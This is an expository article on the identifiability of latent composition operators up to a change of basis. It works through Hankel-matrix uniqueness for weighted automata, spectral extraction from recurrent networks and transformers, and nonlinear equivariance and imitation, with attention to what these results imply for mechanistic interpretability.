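# Identifiability of latent composition operators up to a change of basis, and what it means for mechanistic interpretability

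## What is a latent composition operator, and what does "unique up to a change of basis" mean?

A latent composition operator is a function on a neural network's internal vectors that mirrors some way of combining or changing the network's inputs. "Latent" means that the vectors are inside the network, not in its output. Suppose a network turns "red" into one vector, "car" into a second and "red car" into a third. If a rule produces the third vector from the first two, and the same rule also works for "red door" and "green car", that rule is a latent composition operator. In several settings, the available evidence determines such an operator only "up to a change of basis", meaning that any two operators that fit the evidence equally well are the same operator written in different coordinate systems.

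A network processes an input x in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers called activations. We write the activations from one stage as a vector z, the representation of x. The encoder f is the part of the network up to that stage, so z = f(x). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word or word fragment has its own vector, and each layer adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to.

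Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour in terms of these internal parts, whereas behavioural study looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers usually look for circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's computation that together produce some behaviour, and for features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. In practice, researchers use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit as things they have called features.

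An operator differs from all of these because it is a rule about the whole space, and it can be right or wrong even if nobody has named any direction in it.

### Unary and binary operators

A unary operator maps one vector to another. It can correspond to something outside the network, such as an action, a relation or a modifying word, and in the simplest case it is a matrix A that takes z to Az. A binary operator Φ takes two vectors and returns one. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained small transformers on commands like "jump twice" and "look then walk", and looked for a unary operator for "twice" and a binary one for "then". The step from one layer to the next can also count as a unary operator, as in *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), which treats depth in the network as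 time.

Such a map earns the name of composition operator by meeting a condition. For the unary case, let m(x) be the input x after the change m. Then the condition is

f(m(x)) = A f(x) for every x,

and for the binary case, with x ∘ y the combined input,

f(x ∘ y) = Φ(f(x), f(y)) for every permitted x and y.

Combining inputs and then encoding the result gives the same vector as encoding the inputs and then combining their vectors. In algebra, a map with this property is a homomorphism, and *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) defines a compositional representation by the same property.

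Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026), a study of noun phrases, therefore requires only that ‖f(x ∘ y) − Φ(f(x), f(y))‖ ≤ ε for every valid pair. This bounds the worst case, whereas An and Du's "homomorphism error" averages the same gap over a set of expressions. The average is easier to estimate, but it can stay small even when the gap is large for a few phrases.

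Andreas points out that if each input splits into parts in its own way, and different parts have different vectors, then Φ can always satisfy the condition exactly by being a lookup table that lists the right answer for each pair. The condition is therefore informative only if we restrict Φ in advance, for instance to linear maps. An and Du restrict Φ to linear, bilinear and small-network operators and average their error over these. But the version of their measure that they use in training has nearly the same problem. As they write it, the target vector for "jump twice" is the mean of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the operator receives both vectors as input, so it could fit perfectly by averaging them.

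The restriction also determines how much data is needed. Two matrices that agree on a set of vectors spanning the space agree everywhere, so d linearly independent examples determine a d × d matrix. An arbitrary function can take any value at untested points, so no finite number of examples determines it.

### Why the coordinates are free

A network can be split into two stages, f from the input to z and g from z to the output. For any invertible matrix T, we can insert T after the first stage and T⁻¹ before the second. The internal vector changes from z to Tz, but the output stays the same because g(T⁻¹T f(x)) = g(f(x)). Someone who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't tell the two versions apart.

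In a transformer, the weights can often absorb T. Components read the residual stream through one matrix and write to it through another. If we replace each reading matrix W with WT⁻¹ and multiply everything that writes to the stream by T, we get a network with the same design and behaviour but different activations. Most transformers divide each vector by a measure of its size before a component reads it, so the behaviour stays exactly the same only if T scales all lengths by the same factor. The choice of T is more restricted inside the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each coordinate separately, so ReLU(Tz) equals T ReLU(z) for all z only when T reorders the coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream mostly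 lacks one, so a claim about its 17th coordinate, for example, needs other evidence.

The operators have to change along with the vectors. In the old coordinates a unary operator sends z to Az. In the new coordinates the same step starts at Tz and must end at T(Az), and

T A z = (T A T⁻¹)(T z).

So the new matrix is T A T⁻¹. From right to left, the formula goes back to the old coordinates, applies the old operator and returns to the new ones. The name for this is conjugation. The binary case works the same way, with both inputs going back first:

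Φ_new(u, v) = T Φ(T⁻¹u, T⁻¹v),

or T ∘ Φ ∘ (T⁻¹ × T⁻¹) for short. If the old operator met the homomorphism condition exactly, the new one does too.

A change of basis T alters the formulas of some operators more than others. The formula for vector addition stays the same, since T(T⁻¹u + T⁻¹v) = u + v. Suppose instead that Φ multiplies its two inputs coordinate by coordinate, which an interpreter might describe as one vector gating the other. With T = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] (rows in inner brackets), the first coordinate of the output changes from u₁v₁ to ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) + u₂v₂. This formula no longer looks like gating, although the computation is the same.

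The error ε also depends on T. This T changes a gap of length ε to a length between about 0.87ε and 2.29ε, depending on the gap's direction. A T that shrinks the whole space by a factor of 100 shrinks ε by the same factor without improving the approximation. A reported ε therefore means little unless the scale of the vectors is reported too.

### One rotation, written twice

The matrix A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] turns the plane by 90 degrees. With the same T as above, T⁻¹ = [[0.5, −0.5], [0, 1]], and multiplying out gives

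T A T⁻¹ = [[0.5, −2.5], [0.5, −0.5]].

Every entry of A has changed. The diagonal entries are no longer zero, so each new coordinate no longer depends on just one old coordinate. But the two matrices still perform the same operation, as we can see by following a single point. A sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then back to (1, 0). The new matrix sends the corresponding point, T(1, 0) = (2, 0), to (1, 1), then (−2, 0), then (−1, −1), then back to (2, 0). At every step, the point on the second path is T times the point on the first.

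The first path stays at distance 1 from the origin, while the second alternates between distance 2 and distance √2, so whether the operator preserves length depends on the coordinate system. Four applications bring every point back in either coordinate system, and both matrices have trace 0 and determinant 1. These properties belong to the operator alone, and no change of basis alters them.

### What "identifiable" means

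Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine it. The parameters of a neural network are not identifiable in this sense, because one can renumber the neurons of a layer without changing the output. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition better suited to neural networks. It considers all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss over the entire data distribution. The representation is identifiable up to a class of maps H if, for any two of those settings, with encoders f and f′, some map h in H gives f = h ∘ f′. A looser version lets the two sides differ by ε. Operators are identifiable up to H if, for any two solutions, conjugation by some member of H turns either operator into the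 other.

Identifiability assumes unlimited data and a loss at its minimum. A model may be identifiable in theory even if real training runs stop short of that minimum and reach different solutions. Runs may also agree when the model is not identifiable, because they share an initialisation or an optimiser that favours certain solutions, even though many others would give the same loss.

A trained network's activations are definite numbers that anyone can print, and they may be enough to describe that one network in its own coordinates. Identifiability matters once someone claims that something read from those numbers is more than an accident of one solution, because an equally good solution might have had different numbers in the same places.

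Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that solutions agree with each other, from structural identifiability, which means that they agree with whatever generated the data. Structural identifiability goes back to econometrics around 1950 and requires the extra assumption that there is a true structure to find. Two networks can match perfectly up to a matrix even if neither matches any structure in the world.

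### How much ambiguity is left

Results on identifiability differ mainly in the class H. The table lists the classes from loosest to tightest and shows what happens to the quarter-turn under each.

| Remaining ambiguity | Permitted changes | What remains of the quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Curved as well as linear changes of coordinates | Four applications still return every point; the operator need not be linear |
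| Linear | Any invertible matrix | It is linear, with trace 0 and determinant 1; lengths and angles are lost |
| Rigid | Rotations and reflections, once the data are centred | It is a turn by 90 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Permutation with scaling | Reordering the axes, stretching or flipping each one | The zeros stay on the diagonal; the other entries can change size and sign |
| None | No change | The matrix itself |

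The rows are not perfectly nested, because the fourth row allows stretching one axis, which is not a rigid motion. Fixing the scale first, for example by giving every coordinate unit variance, leaves only reordering and sign flips, which are rigid.

The linear row is enough to recover an operator's structure in the sense of linear algebra. Knowing A up to an invertible matrix T tells us whether A can be undone, how many applications return every vector to where it started, and whether the order matters when A is combined with a second operator known up to the *same* T. Dhor and Chen note that engineers who fit linear dynamical systems to measurements can recover A to exactly this extent, under suitable conditions on the inputs. Those three facts also survive the curved changes of coordinates in the row above, but the operator's linear form may not. For example, z → eᶻ turns addition of numbers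 into multiplication, so at that level of ambiguity we couldn't tell which of the two a network performs.

Naming a single coordinate requires a stronger guarantee. After a change of basis, coordinate i of the new vector is Tᵢ₁z₁ + Tᵢ₂z₂ + … + Tᵢ_d z_d. This is the same quantity as one of the old coordinates, apart from its scale, only if row i of T has exactly one non-zero entry. For this to hold for every coordinate, T must be a permutation with scaling. Classical linear independent component analysis (ICA), which separates independent sources from their mixtures, can recover the sources up to such a T. Nelson and colleagues quote Comon's 1994 theorem, which requires noiseless linear mixing and independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. The order, scale and sign of the sources remain undetermined, but this is rarely a problem.

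A rigid ambiguity can still prevent us from naming the coordinates. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees leaves the quarter-turn's matrix unchanged, because rotations of the plane commute, but it makes each new coordinate an equal mixture of the old two. An interpreter could therefore know the operator's matrix perfectly and still have no grounds for saying what either coordinate stands for. Work on sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, has to rule out this ambiguity by assumption. *Position* (2026), an audit of the assumptions behind causal claims in the field, lists among them that the dictionary recovers the model's true feature basis "rather than an arbitrary rotation".

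## When does input–output behaviour fix linear operators up to a change of basis?

A network's outputs can determine its operators at most up to a change of basis. For linear systems that read strings of symbols and have no superfluous dimensions, the outputs do determine the operators up to a change of basis. If two such systems give the same output on every string, exactly one invertible matrix T turns the first system into the second.

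*Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) traces this theorem to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Rudolf Kalman worked out the control theory version in the early 1960s, for systems driven by a stream of numbers. In 1966, B. L. Ho and Kalman showed how to compute such a system from its responses.

### States, outputs and the Hankel matrix

The system consists of a start vector z₀ with n entries, an n × n matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, and a readout c, which is a row of n numbers. To read a string w, the system starts at z₀ and multiplies the state by each symbol's matrix in turn. It ends at a vector z_w and outputs the number y(w) = c z_w. Computer scientists call this a weighted automaton. Each A_σ is an exact unary composition operator, since appending σ to w changes the state from z_w to A_σ z_w. After a single pulse of input, Kalman's systems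 behave like a weighted automaton with one symbol. The state starts at some vector b, and the outputs are cb, cAb, cA²b and so on.

The two conditions that matter are reachability and observability. The system is reachable if the vectors z_w, over all strings w, span the whole space. It is observable if z = 0 is the only vector for which c A_s z = 0 for every string s, where A_s is the product of the matrices for s. For any two different states of an observable system, there is a string that leads to different outputs when applied to both. A system is minimal if no system with fewer dimensions gives the same outputs.

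The Hankel matrix H is an infinite table of outputs with a column for each prefix p and a row for each suffix s. The entry in column p and row s is y(ps), the output on p followed by s. (Most authors put the prefixes on the rows, but the layout here suits column vectors.) Each column is a function of s that gives the output for every possible continuation of p. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (2026) describes these functions as derivatives of y.

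Since y(ps) = c A_s z_p, the table factors as H = O R, where O has a row c A_s for each suffix s and R has a column z_p for each prefix p. O has n columns, so the rank of H is at most n. Conversely, suppose H has finite rank r, and take the span of its columns as the state space. Reading σ must send the column of p to the column of pσ. The entry of the new column at s equals the entry of the old column at σs, because both are y(pσs). This map is linear because it only selects entries of the old column. If the initial state is the column of the empty string and the readout is the entry at the empty string, the result is a linear system of dimension r.

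The rank of H is therefore the smallest possible dimension, a result that *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) credits to Carlyle and Paz in 1971 and Fliess in 1974. A system is also minimal exactly when it is both reachable (R has rank n) and observable (O has rank n), because the product of R and O has rank n exactly when both matrices do.

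### Why exactly one T fits

Let (z₀, A_σ, c) and (z₀′, A′_σ, c′) be two minimal systems with the same outputs. We want a T with T z₀ = z₀′, T A_σ T⁻¹ = A′_σ for every symbol σ, and c T⁻¹ = c′. Kiefer proves the theorem by comparing two factorisations of H. The proof below uses the states instead.

1. There is at most one candidate. If T sends z₀ to z₀′ and T A_σ = A′_σ T, then adding one symbol at a time shows that T sends z_w to z′_w for every string w. The vectors z_w span the space, so this leaves no freedom.
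2. The rule "send z_w to z′_w" defines a linear map. Suppose that some combination of states in the first system is zero, say Σ αᵢ z_{wᵢ} = 0. Then Σ αᵢ y(wᵢs) = 0 for every suffix s. The second system has the same outputs, so c′A′_s applied to Σ αᵢ z′_{wᵢ} is also zero for every s. By observability, Σ αᵢ z′_{wᵢ} = 0. Every linear relation among the old states therefore holds among the new ones, which is all that a linear map requires.
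3. T is invertible, because the same argument with the systems swapped gives a map back.
4. T conjugates the operators. For any w, T A_σ z_w = T z_{wσ} = z′_{wσ} = A′_σ z′_w = A′_σ T z_w. Since the z_w span the space, T A_σ = A′_σ T.
5. The readouts match, because c′ T z_w = c′ z′_w = y(w) = c z_w for every w, so c′ T = c.

The same change of basis T applies to every symbol's operator, so input–output behaviour also determines relations between the operators, such as whether reading "ab" always leaves a minimal system in the same state as reading "ba".

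For any two minimal systems with the same outputs, exactly one matrix T converts the first into the second. But every invertible T converts a given minimal system into a minimal system with the same outputs. The outputs therefore fix the system only up to an invertible linear change of basis (the linear row of the earlier table), and they don't determine what individual coordinates mean. If we compared only the operators, ignoring the start vector and the readout, several matrices could fit the same pair. For example, the 45-degree rotation leaves the quarter-turn's matrix unchanged but changes the start vector and the readout.

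### Counting the letter a

Consider strings over the letters a and b, and a system that outputs the number of a's. It can use

A_a = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], A_b = the identity, z₀ = (0, 1), c = (1, 0).

After n a's the state is (n, 1). The constant 1 in the second coordinate is what each a adds to the first.

Now suppose that we see only the outputs. With the empty string and "a" as both prefixes and suffixes, the table is H = [[0, 1], [1, 2]]. Its determinant is −1, so its rank is 2 and no one-dimensional linear system can produce these outputs. A second table has an extra a between prefix and suffix, giving H_a = [[1, 2], [2, 3]]. In terms of the hidden system, H = O R and H_a = O A_a R, where O and R now contain only the chosen suffixes and prefixes. Therefore

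H_a H⁻¹ = O A_a R R⁻¹ O⁻¹ = O A_a O⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the hidden operator after a change of basis, and the left-hand side needs nothing but outputs. With H⁻¹ = [[−2, 1], [1, 0]], the product is

H_a H⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [−1, 2]].

We can check this against the original system. The rows of O are c = (1, 0) and c A_a = (1, 1), so T = O = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and T A_a T⁻¹ is indeed [[0, 1], [−1, 2]]. For the letter b, H_b = H, so the recovered operator is the identity.

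In the recovered system, the state after n a's is (n, n + 1), which is the present output and the output after one more a. The start vector and readout are again (0, 1) and (1, 0). An interpreter with the first system would report a counter and a constant, while one with the second would report two counters one step apart, and the outputs give no reason to prefer either description. Both operators have trace 2, determinant 1 and 1 as their only eigenvalue (a factor by which an operator scales some nonzero vector).

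### When the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that we know the outputs on all strings. If we know that neither system has more than n dimensions, strings of length up to 2n − 1 are enough, because Kiefer shows that two such systems that differ must differ on one of these strings. In the example, this means length 3, the length of the longest string in H_a. Without a limit on the dimension, no finite set of strings is enough. For example, a four-dimensional system can output 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the first four strings of a's and 0 on every longer one.

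The choice of strings also matters. If we had used the empty string and "b" as prefixes, the two columns of H would have been equal, and we would have detected only one of the two dimensions.

A small measurement error can greatly change the recovered operator. If we measure y(aa) as 2.1 instead of 2 and every other value is exact, the recovered operator is [[0, 1], [−1.41, 2.1]], whose eigenvalues are complex with size about 1.19. Its outputs therefore oscillate with growing size instead of counting the a's. For four, five, six and seven a's, they are about 3.3, 2.8, 1.1 and −1.5 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. In larger tables, noise also hides the dimension, because small random errors almost always give a finite square table full rank. Analysts therefore have to choose a threshold below which they treat a contribution as noise.

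We lose much more if we see only a label that depends on the output, such as whether the count is above zero. The operator [[2, 1], [0, 1]], which doubles the count before adding 1, gives the same labels as the counter. So does [[0, 1], [0, 1]], which sets the count to 1 and keeps it there. The first has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and the second has 0 and 1, so no change of basis relates them to the counter or to each other. The labels don't even determine whether reading an a can be undone. An observer who sees only a language model's top choice of next word is in this position, whereas one who sees the probabilities, or enough random samples to estimate them, only has to deal with noise.

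Finally, the readout and the updates have to be linear. If the counter outputs 1/(1 + n) instead of n, its state and operators are unchanged, but the entries of H for strings of a's become 1/(i + j + 1), where i and j are the lengths of the prefix and suffix. These entries form the Hilbert matrix, whose top-left square blocks are all invertible. H therefore has infinite rank, and no finite-dimensional linear system can produce these outputs.

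Even when the rank is finite, it determines less about a nonlinear network. A network that stores only n and adds 1 each time it reads an *a* can count with one dimension, while a linear system needs more because adding a constant is not strictly a linear map. The theorem describes the smallest linear system that produces the network's outputs, but leaves open how that system relates to the network's own state. Dhor and Chen use the Koopman operator to look for linearity in functions of the state instead.

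### Networks with more dimensions than they need

Minimality is the condition that trained networks are most likely to violate, because engineers choose a network's width before training and usually make it wider than the task needs. If we add a third coordinate to the counter that counts b's and that the readout ignores, the outputs stay the same, as they would under any other update rule for that coordinate. An interpreter could still train a simple model to decode the number of b's from the state without error, even though that number doesn't affect the network's output.

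The general picture comes from choosing a basis in three blocks. The first block spans the states that are reachable but invisible, meaning combinations of the z_w that give zero output after every continuation. The second completes the reachable states, and the third completes the whole space. Every operator of the system then has the form

A_σ = [[F, \*, \*], [0, M_σ, \*], [0, 0, G]].

The zeros appear because reading another symbol keeps a reachable state reachable and an invisible state invisible. The start vector has no component in the third block, and the readout is zero on the first block. Multiplying everything out shows that the outputs depend only on the M_σ and the middle parts of the start vector and readout, so F, G and the starred entries can be anything.

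The theorem applies to the middle block because that block is a minimal system. Behaviour therefore fixes a trained linear network up to a change of basis only on the part of its state that is reachable and observable. More exactly, it fixes how the operators act on reachable states, ignoring differences that never affect the output. Because of the starred entries, even this part has no unique position within the larger space.

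The eigenvalues of a matrix in this form are those of F, M_σ and G together, so the eigenvalues of a network's full weight matrix include some that its behaviour doesn't determine. Kiefer's procedure removes these by first restricting the system to its reachable states and then removing the components that never affect the readout. The number of operations grows with the cube of the dimension. The procedure requires the linear system's matrices as input, and a trained nonlinear network doesn't provide them.

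### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a hidden vector as it reads each input symbol, so it is the natural place to apply the theorem. The usual method, spectral learning, extends the calculation of H_a H⁻¹ to large and noisy tables. It fills a finite block of H and applies a singular value decomposition, which writes the block as a sum of rank-one tables ordered by size. Keeping the r largest gives a factorisation H ≈ P S, and the operator for σ is P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that is not square.

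Any other factorisation of the same rank-r table gives the same operators in a different basis. The basis given by the singular value decomposition depends on which strings are in the table, so changing the strings can rotate it. The coordinates of an automaton obtained this way are no better candidates for features than those in any other basis.

*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2018) identified the networks to which the theorem applies exactly. In a second-order recurrent network, the next state depends on products of input and state coordinates. If the network has no further nonlinearity and reserves one input coordinate for each symbol, it is a weighted automaton with one state per unit. The paper also extended the method to inputs that are real vectors. Given noiseless outputs on enough random sequences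 of three suitable lengths, the extended method recovers a minimal network exactly with probability one.

They tested this on a random linear network with five units, training on 20 to 20,000 sequences of each length and testing on 1,000 longer ones. Given enough data, all four versions of the method approached the right function, even with noisy outputs. LSTMs, a standard nonlinear recurrent design, did poorly on the same task. Training a linear network by gradient descent from random starting weights always failed, although gradient descent did improve solutions that the spectral method had found first. The method needed more data when the rank was set too high, and it failed when the rank was set too low. Some versions occasionally produced wildly inaccurate models because of numerical instability, and the experimenters replaced these with the zero function. Rabusseau and colleagues used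 the method to learn linear networks from data, not to extract an automaton from a trained nonlinear network.

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, studied trained nonlinear networks. They used 48 synthetic problems from the PAutomaC competition, in which a hidden probabilistic machine with 6 to 73 states generates strings, and two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled out in characters and one of fuel readings from trucks. For each, they trained a network with two layers of gated recurrent units, filled the Hankel table with the probabilities that the network assigned to whole strings, and extracted automata of rank 1 to 100.

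The table shows five of the synthetic problems. The perplexity ratio compares how well the network and the automaton predict test strings. A ratio of 1 means they predict equally well, and a lower ratio means the automaton predicts worse. The ranking score compares the automaton's five most likely next symbols with the network's, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Problem | Best perplexity ratio (rank) | Test strings with negative "probability" | Best ranking score (rank) |
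|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.37 (16) | 25% | 0.79 (19) |
| 18 | 0.75 (88) | 24% | 0.60 (95) |
| 21 | 1.05 (12) | 37% | 0.54 (69) |
| 37 | 1.00 (11) | 0% | 1.00 (98) |
| 38 | 1.00 (5) | 2% | 1.00 (82) |

Ayache and colleagues call the match remarkable on all problems but 9 and 18, and the perplexity ratio supports this. But the ratio can miss large errors. On problem 21, the automaton seems by this measure to do slightly better than the network, yet it ranks the next symbols badly and gives more than a third of the test strings a negative number instead of a probability. The experimenters replaced these numbers with 10⁻³⁰ so that they could compute the ratio. Their formula gives unlikely strings little weight, so errors on those strings barely change the ratio. The scores also somewhat overstate the match, because each is the best over all ranks and table sizes, chosen on the same strings used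 for the evaluation.

Problem 37 bears more directly on identifiability. The machine behind it has 69 states, but an automaton of rank 11 matches the network's perplexity. Perhaps the machine's Hankel matrix has a rank lower than 69, or perhaps the remaining dimensions contribute too little to notice. Matching perplexity is too loose a test to distinguish these cases, so it doesn't establish the minimal dimension that the theorem needs. Ayache and colleagues also don't examine the network's internals. They show that a linear system can imitate the network's outputs, but not whether the network's hidden vector contains that system's state, up to a matrix.

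Other methods do examine the hidden vectors. Some group them into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of an automaton. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) lists several such methods. The result depends on where the cluster boundaries are, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine where to put them.

### Hankel matrices of language models

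Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a similar matrix to the Hankel matrix for language models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Its rows are histories, its columns are pairs of a continuation and a next token, and its entries are logits, the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities. With up to 10,000 histories and as many continuations, they found that the singular values follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to about i^(−0.536) for OLMo-7b. If the matrix had an exact finite rank, the singular values beyond that rank would be zero.

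Golowich and colleagues point out that any exponent above ½ allows a good approximation whose rank stays constant however large the table grows. For an untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b, the exponent was about 0.374. But 0.536 is barely above the threshold. If the power law held for an infinite table, capturing 90% of its total squared size would take more than ten trillion dimensions. A table can therefore have low rank in this sense without having a minimal linear system of practical size.

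They also prove that a language model has exact rank d in this sense if and only if it is equivalent to a system with a d-dimensional state, in which each token multiplies the state by a matrix and the logits are linear in the state. The matrix for a token may differ from one position in the text to the next. This weakens uniqueness considerably, because the basis may also change at every position t. The operator A_t then becomes T_t A_t T_{t−1}⁻¹, which is no longer a conjugation, so its eigenvalues can change. If the matrices for some token are invertible, we can choose the bases so that this token's operator is the identity at every position.

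In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose applying spectral learning directly to transformers. They consider a single attention layer, which outputs a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that depend on the latest token. They first rewrite the layer as a recurrent network that keeps running totals. This network needs the final token's query, the vector that sets the weights, from its first step, so its state can't be reused when the text grows by a token. As printed, the construction also divides by the sum of the weights twice. Neither problem affects the extraction, because the Hankel table is built only from the layer's outputs.

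The extraction takes all strings up to some length θ and keeps the r largest singular values of the table. If the table has rank r, the automaton is exact on those strings. Otherwise, its error on each string is at most a constant times the part of the table that was discarded. For attention, r will generally have to grow with θ. For example, a layer that weights all tokens equally can compute the fraction of a's in a string. For a string of i a's followed by j b's, this fraction is i/(i + j), and a table with these entries has infinite rank.

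The size of the table is a further obstacle, since it has roughly as many rows as there are strings of length θ. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is already 2.5 billion rows at θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues name this exponential growth as the main barrier and have not run the method on a real transformer.

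## What changes when nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed?

The uniqueness theorem for linear systems assumes a linear readout, so two solutions can differ only by a matrix. If the readout can be any invertible function, two solutions can also differ by a nonlinear change of coordinates. Then, even if we know the update rule, we can determine the hidden state only up to invertible maps that commute with the rule. If we don't know the rule, two rules that an interpreter would call different algorithms can fit the same observations.

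Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) proved both results in *Properties from Mechanisms*. In their setup, a mechanism m takes a hidden state z to m(z) at each step, and the observer sees only x = g(z). In their running example, z contains the positions and velocities of bouncing balls, m is the law of motion, and g draws the balls as an image. The function g can be as complicated as we like, provided that different states give different images. The learner tries to recover its inverse, the encoder g⁻¹.

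### When we know the update rule

When the state moves by m, the observation moves from x to g(m(g⁻¹(x))). Suppose that we know m and see every possible pair of successive observations. A learner who proposes an invertible g̃ in place of g fits all of them if

g̃ ∘ m ∘ g̃⁻¹ = g ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹,

where ∘ means "after". Let a = g̃⁻¹ ∘ g, the map that converts the true state into the learner's version of it. The theorem is that g̃ fits exactly when a commutes with m, meaning that a(m(z)) = m(a(z)) for every z.

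1. Suppose that g̃ fits. Apply g̃⁻¹ to both sides and set x = g(z). The left side becomes m(a(z)) and the right side becomes a(m(z)), so a commutes with m.
2. Suppose that a commutes with m. Since g̃ = g ∘ a⁻¹, we get g̃ ∘ m ∘ g̃⁻¹ = g ∘ a⁻¹ ∘ m ∘ a ∘ g⁻¹ = g ∘ a⁻¹ ∘ a ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹ = g ∘ m ∘ g⁻¹, so g̃ fits.

Ahuja and colleagues call the maps that commute with m its equivariances. If a law of motion has the same form in metres and in inches, for example, no amount of video reveals which unit z uses. If nothing ever moves, m is the identity, every invertible map commutes with it, and the observations don't restrict the encoder at all. (Later sections return to this impossibility for data without structure.)

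If several known rules act on the same state, and we know which one acts at each step, then the map a has to commute with all of them. Adding a second rule therefore never increases the ambiguity, and it reduces it most when the two rules share few equivariances.

### A rotation and a reflection

The quarter-turn J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] shows how much a single rule leaves open. For a matrix A = [[p, q], [r, s]],

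A J = [[q, −p], [s, −r]] and J A = [[−r, −s], [p, q]].

These are equal exactly when s = p and q = −r. The matrices that commute with J, its commutant, are therefore those of the form aI + bJ, which rotate and scale the plane. The reflection R = diag(1, −1) commutes with aI + bJ only if b = 0, so only multiples of the identity commute with both J and R. If we allow only linear changes of coordinates, knowing these two operators fixes the coordinates up to one overall scale factor, which may be negative.

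If we allow nonlinear changes of coordinates, many more of them leave J and R the same. Any map z → h(|z|)z, where |z| is the length of z, commutes with J and R because neither operator changes lengths. It is invertible if h is continuous and positive and r·h(r) increases without limit as r does. With h(r) = 1 + r², the points (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which lie on a line, go to (3, −3), (2, 0) and (3, 3), which don't. Cubing each coordinate also commutes with both operators. So knowing both matrices exactly isn't enough to tell whether three states lie on a line.

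We can remove the nonlinear maps by adding a rule that shrinks the space and assuming that a is differentiable at the origin. Suppose we also know the rule z → z/2. Then a(z/2) = a(z)/2, and applying this n times gives a(z) = 2ⁿ a(z/2ⁿ). Because a is differentiable at the origin, the right-hand side approaches a linear function of z as n grows. So a is linear and, as before, must be a multiple of the identity. Without differentiability, nonlinear maps can remain. For example, the map that multiplies z by (|z₁| + |z₂|)/|z| commutes with all three rules but is not differentiable at the origin.

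Ahuja and colleagues use shifts instead. Their rules are mᵢ(z) = Mz + bᵢ, where M is a known invertible matrix and the bᵢ are d + 1 known offsets in d dimensions, with the differences bᵢ − b₁ linearly independent for i ≠ 1. Differentiating a(Mz + bᵢ) = M a(z) + bᵢ shows that the derivative of a at Mz + bᵢ is the same for every i, so it doesn't change when we move by bᵢ − b₁. Under a further regularity condition, the derivative is therefore constant, and a(z) = Az + p. Substituting this back gives A(bᵢ − b₁) = bᵢ − b₁ for every i, so A = I and Mp = p.

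They conclude that the encoder is fixed up to an offset p. The last equation also forces p = 0 unless M has 1 as an eigenvalue. The quarter-turn J does not have 1 as an eigenvalue, so J with three suitable offsets fixes the coordinates completely, and the reflection isn't needed.

The theorem needs its regularity condition even for analytic functions (those that equal their own power series near each point). The paper conjectures that every analytic function satisfies the condition, but the one-dimensional map z → z + ½ sin z is a counterexample. It is analytic and invertible, and it commutes with both z → z + 2π and z → z + 4π. The theorem's other assumptions all hold here, but its conclusion fails.

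### When we don't know the update rule

An interpreter usually has to work out the rule as well as the coordinates. The learner now proposes both g̃ and a rule m̃ from some set of candidates. The same proof shows that the pair fits exactly when a ∘ m = m̃ ∘ a, or equivalently

m̃ = a ∘ m ∘ a⁻¹.

The proposed rule m̃ is the true rule m conjugated by a. If m̃ = m, then a is an equivariance, as before. If m̃ is a different candidate, Ahuja and colleagues say that one rule imitates the other. They prove that equivariance and imitation are the only sources of ambiguity. When there are several rules, the same a has to work for all of them.

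Their example of imitation is u + v = log(eᵘ · eᵛ). One network could store a number n as n and add, while another stores it as eⁿ and multiplies. Given 2 and 3, both can report 5, because the second network's later layers can take a logarithm. An interpreter would say that the first network contains an adder and the second a multiplier, but the two operators are the same up to an invertible map. Studies that use nonlinear maps to align a network's states with a proposed algorithm have the same problem. Under any invertible map, the order and grouping of the inputs still don't matter, and combining any element with the identity (0 in the first network, 1 in the second) still leaves it unchanged.

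The ambiguity depends heavily on the set of candidates. If the set contains every function that a large network can compute, then every a has a matching imitator, and the observations don't restrict a at all. Adding candidates that the system never uses can increase the ambiguity but never reduce it. If the system itself uses more rules, however, the ambiguity may shrink.

Suppose that a network both adds and multiplies positive numbers, that a also takes positive values, and that addition and multiplication are the only candidates.

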